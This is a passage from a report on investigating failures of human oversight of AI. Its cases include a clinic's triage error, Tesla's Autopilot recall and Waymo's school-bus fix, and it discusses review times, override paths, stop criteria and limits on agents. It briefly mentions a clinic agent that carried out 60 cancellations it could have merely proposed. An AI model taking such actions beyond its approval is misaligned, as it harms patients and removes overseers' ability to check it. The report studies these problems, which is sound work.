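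Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 randomly chosen texts by hand and revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied, but they did not compare the model's labels with an independent set. The share of labels in each category changed by only 1–3% when they reworded the instructions, though individual labels could have changed more. For example, the model could label 10% of the articles "training" under each of two versions of the instructions, but label entirely different articles each time.

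Inferring causes is harder than extracting responses, because news articles often omit causes. Mylius's early fault-tree work used a language model to infer them. In a fault tree of the clinic's incident, the top event is the missed heart attack, which requires a wrong rating, the doctor's approval and the absence of a later check. The doctor could have approved the rating because of haste, trust in the system or a symptom missing from the screen. A model given only the statement that "the doctor approved the rating within seconds" could reasonably infer haste, but the stored screen would show that the symptom was missing.

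Sidhu and colleagues describe Mylius's work as a demonstration and give no results comparing the causes in its fault trees with those an investigation had established. Such trees are useful for generating questions, but there is no basis yet for treating their branches as findings.

Models have been tested more with HFACS. On the 200 drone reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 654 codes that applied and added 304 that did not. Organisational causes made up the largest share of the omissions. Experts produced the answer key by checking another language model's labels, which may have made GPT-4o look better than it was. Current models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which is old, but they cannot recover facts that the report leaves out.

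A researcher could test this on finished investigations by giving a model only the early news coverage of an accident and comparing the causes it identifies with those in the final official report. Experts would find this test difficult too. When Stanton and colleagues mapped the Tempe crash from early sources, they missed the role of Uber's own braking software.

### Why 50 failures can mean good or bad oversight

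None of these collections shows how often human oversight fails. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of errors that reached a reviewer, including those the reviewer caught. Three hospital groups could each have 50 incidents in which a reviewer missed a system's error and still have different failure rates, because their reviewers may have caught different numbers of errors.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
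|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by reviewers | 9,950 | 50 | 50 |
| Missed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught | 99.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Missed errors per 10,000 decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |

Group A has excellent reviewers and a poor AI system. Group B has the same rate of missed errors per decision, but only because its system rarely makes mistakes. Its reviewers catch no larger a share of errors than those in Group C, where patients face 100 times the risk. An incident database would contain 50 entries for each group. If journalists had covered only one group, it might contain none for the other two.

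Even the 50 is uncertain. Like the 100 incidents that Walsh and Schulker sorted, the cases come mostly from news coverage, which Hoffmann notes favours striking events and topics of current debate. Companies seldom disclose incidents themselves. Entries can also differ greatly in how much harm they cover. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, note that the database treats the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a single incident, although the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Another entry covers an American investigation into more than a dozen fatal car accidents. Changes in the number of entries therefore do not show whether oversight is getting better or worse.

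Leaving out the errors that reviewers caught also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose reviewers had more than 100 cases waiting in 40 of the 50 incidents at Group B. If their queues were equally long for 40 of the 50 errors they caught, queue length made no visible difference. If their queues were that long for only 10 of those 50, long queues are a likely cause. An analyst who has only the failures cannot tell these situations apart.

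### Which conclusions hold up?

Findings about what was physically possible are the most reliable. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and that fact does not depend on the investigators' method. Investigators can also use records to establish that a symptom never appeared on a screen or that a reviewer lacked permission to change a rating. These facts can rule out a proposed fix, such as more training for a reviewer who never received the information.

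Collections of cases can show that a type of failure exists, since one well-documented case is enough for that. The ETS case, for example, shows that requiring two people to agree does not guarantee an effective check. Claims about a reviewer's state of mind, or about the relative importance of causes far from the event, are less reliable, especially when they come from a single analyst. Existing collections cannot support claims that oversight failures cause a certain share of AI harm or that one cause of failure is the most common.

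Near-miss reporting would supply some of the missing cases in which someone caught an error. Aviation and other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses because it requires actual harm. A clinic could start by recording every rating that a doctor changes, along with the reason and the length of the queue at the time. These records would still omit errors that nobody noticed.

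A second reader can help estimate how many errors the doctor missed. Suppose the doctor catches 40 wrong ratings in a month. A colleague who reads the same messages without seeing the doctor's decisions catches 30, including 20 that the doctor also caught, so the doctor caught two-thirds of the errors the colleague found. If the doctor caught the same share of all errors, there were about 60 in total (40 ÷ 2/3). Together the two found 50, so they both missed about 10. The true number will be higher if they tend to miss the same errors, for example because both read the same clipped summaries.

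Staff also have to be willing to report near misses. If a clinic's near-miss reports double, the clinic may have become more dangerous, or its doctors may have stopped fearing punishment. Regularly checking a random sample of ratings would help show which explanation is right, because it does not depend on staff reports.

Independent double coding would do the most to make findings about causes more trustworthy. Two analysts would code each incident separately, publish their kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) for every category, and only then discuss their differences. Analysts who talk first may appear to agree because one has persuaded the other. Mumtaz and colleagues list a comparison with expert coding as future work. Coding even 100 of their 480 incidents twice would show which categories are too vague to count reliably.

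Analysts should also mark how certain each cause is, because double coding cannot supply missing facts. One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database already separates "known" causes of technical failure from "potential" ones, according to Paeth and colleagues. For oversight failures, "the doctor approved the rating" would be a known cause and "the doctor trusted the system too much" would be a potential one. Analysts could then count the known causes separately to see how few incidents have them.

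## Which corrective actions follow, and do they repair oversight?

If the clinic's investigators establish that the jaw ache never appeared on the doctor's screen, their recommendation should address the screen. For each contributing factor that the evidence supports, investigators look for a change that would remove it or reduce its effect. They then name who will make the change, by when, and what measurement will show whether it worked.

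### The action hierarchy

Patient-safety teams rank possible changes with a scale called the action hierarchy. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed it, and the National Patient Safety Foundation included it in *RCA²* (2015), a guide to investigating harm in hospitals. Strong actions change the system so that safety depends less on anyone's attention. Intermediate actions support the person doing the work, and weak ones rely on people remembering or trying harder. Under the guide, each investigation should produce at least one strong or intermediate action.

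| Strength | Typical remedies for AI oversight | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Remove a permission, block a step until a condition is met, or withdraw the AI system from a task | The "approve" button stays locked until the doctor opens the full message |
| Intermediate | Shorter queues, clearer screens, checklists, practice on simulated cases | The screen shows the patient's own words, and each shift has a limit on approvals |
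| Weak | Training courses, warnings, new policies, double checks | A course on how heart attacks present in women |

A double check ranks lower than many organisations would expect. Its low rank makes sense if the second person relies on the first, or on the same summary.

Investigators often recommend weak actions. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 investigations in Australian hospitals, classing 8% as strong and 48% as weak. A weak action such as a training course is cheap and a manager can announce it within a week, whereas a stronger one, such as changing the clinic's screen, requires the vendor's cooperation.

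The hierarchy predicts which kinds of action tend to work, but it does not measure whether a particular action did. It ranks a locked "approve" button as a strong action, but a doctor with 140 ratings to approve may still open each message and close it unread.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add driver safeguards to Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The driver must supervise Autopilot constantly, and is therefore a reviewer on the loop. The recall followed a long investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which set out its evidence in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

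Investigators reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. Another 145 involved a loss of grip, for example on a wet road. In 111 more, the driver had apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving.

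Investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in eight. The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Autopilot's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among manufacturers because it combined weak driver checks with a system usable in a wide range of conditions.

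Tesla's remedy had five parts. The ratings in the last column apply the action hierarchy to them.

| Problem | Change | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel the steering without noticing | An optional setting turns off the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably | Intermediate |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls there | Intermediate |
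| Drivers stop attending as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Intermediate |
| Drivers disengage from the task | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs | Strong, but only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models | Weak |

In the second row, Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot off the highway, but it chose to check their attention more strictly. The same choice between restricting a system's use and monitoring its users more closely recurs in AI remedies.

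In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. By early May it had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five an accidental override. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, the regulator found no sign that the update had changed when the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he struggled to believe Tesla had much analysis proving the changes would improve safety.

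The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash, but not whether it prevented any. From August 2022 to August 2023, NHTSA counted 68 frontal crashes, or between five and six a month. The count for the nearly five months between the recall and the letter was nine, or about two a month. The apparent improvement is large but uncertain, because the later count was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and neither figure accounts for the distance driven. Tesla's crash data is also incomplete, because its cars mostly report crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags.

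NHTSA therefore demanded the missing figures from Tesla. It asked for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, and for the number of cars using the optional setting. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on people.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention after the update. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party list, still showed the inquiry as open in spring 2026. No finding on the remedy's effectiveness appears to have been published by early December, almost three years after the recall.

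Since 23 January 2026, new Teslas in North America have come with cruise control but no automatic steering as standard, according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). Tesla made the change amid a dispute with California over the name "Autopilot", so it was not simply a response to the crashes. Buyers who want automatic steering must subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also needs an attentive driver. NHTSA is investigating that system separately after identifying nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. A Tesla update might have prevented only three of the nine, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

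Changing the AI system itself does not guarantee a repair either. Waymo's driverless cars had been passing stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing, and the company finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's investigation happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why the fix had not stopped them. Waymo's fix would rank above most of Tesla's in the action hierarchy, yet its failure was easier to detect, because a car passing a school bus is visible while a driver's inattention often has no visible result.

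### What trials of remedies have found

One popular remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI system's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They did not take longer, but they found the advice less useful and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

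A larger trial found that giving an opinion before seeing the AI system's did not clearly improve accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases. Those who saw the system's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. The system was usually right, so the trial mainly measured how well clinicians used good advice. Judging first can help more where the system makes errors that a person working alone would not.

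Planting known errors in the workload addresses another problem, which is that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

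If the clinic's system gets 2% of ratings wrong, adding 12 planted errors to a queue of 140 would raise the share of wrong ratings to nearly 10%. The doctor would have about 9% more messages to read. Because errors would be more common, he would probably also challenge more correct ratings. No comparable trial has established how much planting errors improves the review of AI outputs, so the clinic would have to measure the effect itself.

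Showing uncertainty has more direct support. In the 2026 trial of behavioural nudges, traffic-light ratings and accuracy figures raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points. The benefit depends on whether the warnings appear on the right cases, and Kasneci and Kasneci cite research in which badly calibrated confidence made people's reliance on AI worse.

Flagging uncertain ratings can help or hurt oversight, depending on how many of the errors are flagged. Suppose 60 of the clinic's 3,000 monthly ratings are wrong and doctors catch 30% of them, or 18. The clinic then flags 300 ratings as uncertain. Doctors now catch 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the rest, because they skim the unflagged ratings. If the flags cover 45 of the 60 errors, doctors catch about 38. If the flags cover only 15, doctors catch about 17, slightly fewer than before.

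Having a second reviewer check every case takes a lot of staff time. Sweden's MASAI trial tested a more selective approach on about 106,000 women having mammograms. Two radiologists read each scan in the ordinary group, while in the other group an AI system sorted the scans by risk and only those with the highest risk went to two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group. False positive rates were almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. The radiologists could also see the system's marks on the scans, so the trial does not isolate the effect of assigning the second reader selectively. It does show that an organisation can sometimes concentrate a second check where it is most useful. The clinic could not safely let its own software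 choose the cases, because that software rated the woman with the aching jaw as routine.

### Minimum review times, override paths and stop criteria

Some proposals from 2026 would turn good oversight into rules that an outsider can check. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organisations track review times and overrides, and that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. They would let low-risk actions run automatically, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and send high-risk ones for independent verification. Their paper does not test any of these recommendations.

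A minimum review time is the easiest rule to write. At 30 seconds per rating, 140 ratings take 70 minutes, and at three minutes they take seven hours. If the clinic sets the longer minimum without changing the rota, the doctor cannot comply. A timer also can't ensure that the doctor reads the message while it is on the screen. In the coding experiment, people who caught defects spent longer on the task, but forcing the others to wait might not have helped them.

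The nearest experimental evidence is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people AI advice on choosing healthier ingredients. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to decide before seeing it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers will probably look for ways around them. The study did not test a legal or contractual minimum in a real workplace.

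The clinic can measure an override path if the log shows when the reviewer objected, when the change took effect and whether anyone reversed it. It could test the path by inserting a fictional patient, having the doctor change the rating, and timing how long the patient takes to appear on the urgent list. It should also run this drill on an evening when the senior colleague has gone home.

Stop criteria are results, chosen in advance, that will halt the system. One example is OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert. The company adopted it after the July 2026 attack, so the attack is not evidence of whether staff will follow it. Such a rule does remove one difficulty that the responders of 27 June may have faced, because staff no longer have to prove that an alert is serious before stopping a run.

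### Strengthen the reviewer or limit the system?

These remedies reflect a disagreement about whether to improve a weak reviewer's job or to stop depending on the reviewer and restrict what the AI system can do.

The argument for strengthening human reviewers is that they can catch errors nobody predicted. The clinic's word filter could find only listed phrases, while a doctor reading the full message might recognise an unusual description of a heart attack. Reviewers may also perform poorly because their work is badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where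 the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted clearly defined responsibilities and colleagues to consult. The workshops did not measure whether a redesigned job would help them catch more errors.

One argument for limiting the system is that better instructions and monitoring have often failed, as Uber's ban on phones did before the Tempe crash. Ben Green's argument also applies, because an organisation can promise a better reviewer and so keep using a system it could not otherwise justify. A limit also works at any hour, however tired the staff are. Kasneci and Kasneci want software outside the AI model to decide which actions the model may take, and to refuse when it is unclear who gave an instruction. With such a limit, the clinic's agent could have proposed the 60 cancellations but not carried them out.

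The Autopilot crashes support both sides. In 59 of the 109 cases, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard, so better engagement could have prevented many crashes. Other manufacturers' systems keep drivers involved by letting them adjust the steering without switching the automation off. But the drivers who crashed had passed Tesla's attention checks, so relying on those checks was risky. In eight cases, even an attentive driver would have had less than two seconds to see the hazard and might only have reduced the severity of the crash.

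Strengthening human review is reasonable when reviewers can see the error, have time to act, and catch enough errors in tests under ordinary conditions. Limits on the AI system's actions are more suitable when harm is irreversible or happens faster than a person can respond. These limits require someone to define the dangerous actions in advance and enforce the limits outside the system, which is easier for "delete live records" than for "give a misleading summary".

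Limits can also add to doctors' work. If the clinic no longer let its system rate messages as routine, doctors would have to read those messages in full. With 100 of them in the evening queue, at two minutes each, the doctor would need another three hours and 20 minutes. Without more staff, urgent patients further down the queue would wait longer. The clinic could start with a narrower limit, such as requiring doctors to read in full every message from a patient with a known heart risk, but that would not have protected a woman with no such history.

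If nobody has tested whether the reviewer can do the job, the organisation should limit the system first and relax the limit as results come in. Otherwise, patients or road users bear the risk while the organisation finds out.

### Checking that a repaired layer catches errors

Suppose the clinic decides to show doctors each patient's full message. It first has to confirm that the new screen is in use, because Tesla's recall shows that a feature can be installed but switched off. It then needs evidence that doctors catch more errors, and that the change has not caused new problems elsewhere.

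Waiting to see whether another patient is harmed is a poor way to test the new screen. If the clinic misses an average of two heart attacks a year, it has about a 61% chance of missing none in the next three months even if the screen makes no difference (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61).

Planted errors give an answer sooner. If doctors catch 20 of 40 with the old screen and 32 of 40 with the new one, the catch rate has risen by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 50. The clinic should give the new screen to half its doctors first and test both groups in the same weeks. Otherwise a quieter month or an update to the AI system could explain the improvement. The planted errors should include the original message and others that describe different illnesses in unexpected words, because a repair that helps doctors catch only the original error is of little use.

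The clinic also has to count false alarms. If doctors used to challenge 2% of the 2,940 correct ratings each month and now challenge 8%, they will raise about 176 more false alarms. They will also catch about 18 more of the 60 errors. That is roughly ten extra false alarms for each extra error caught, which may be acceptable if checking one takes two minutes but not if each requires an ambulance.

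Before the test, the clinic should decide what result would count as failure. It might require doctors to catch at least 28 of the 40 planted errors, and withdraw the "routine" rating if they don't. Doctors who catch 80% of errors on average would fail this test about 4% of the time, while doctors who catch only half would fail it more than 99% of the time. The clinic would need to repeat the test after changes to the summaries, the queue or the staff. Tesla changed the sensitivity of one of its new attention checks after the recall, so a successful test of the original version would not have shown how well the later one worked.
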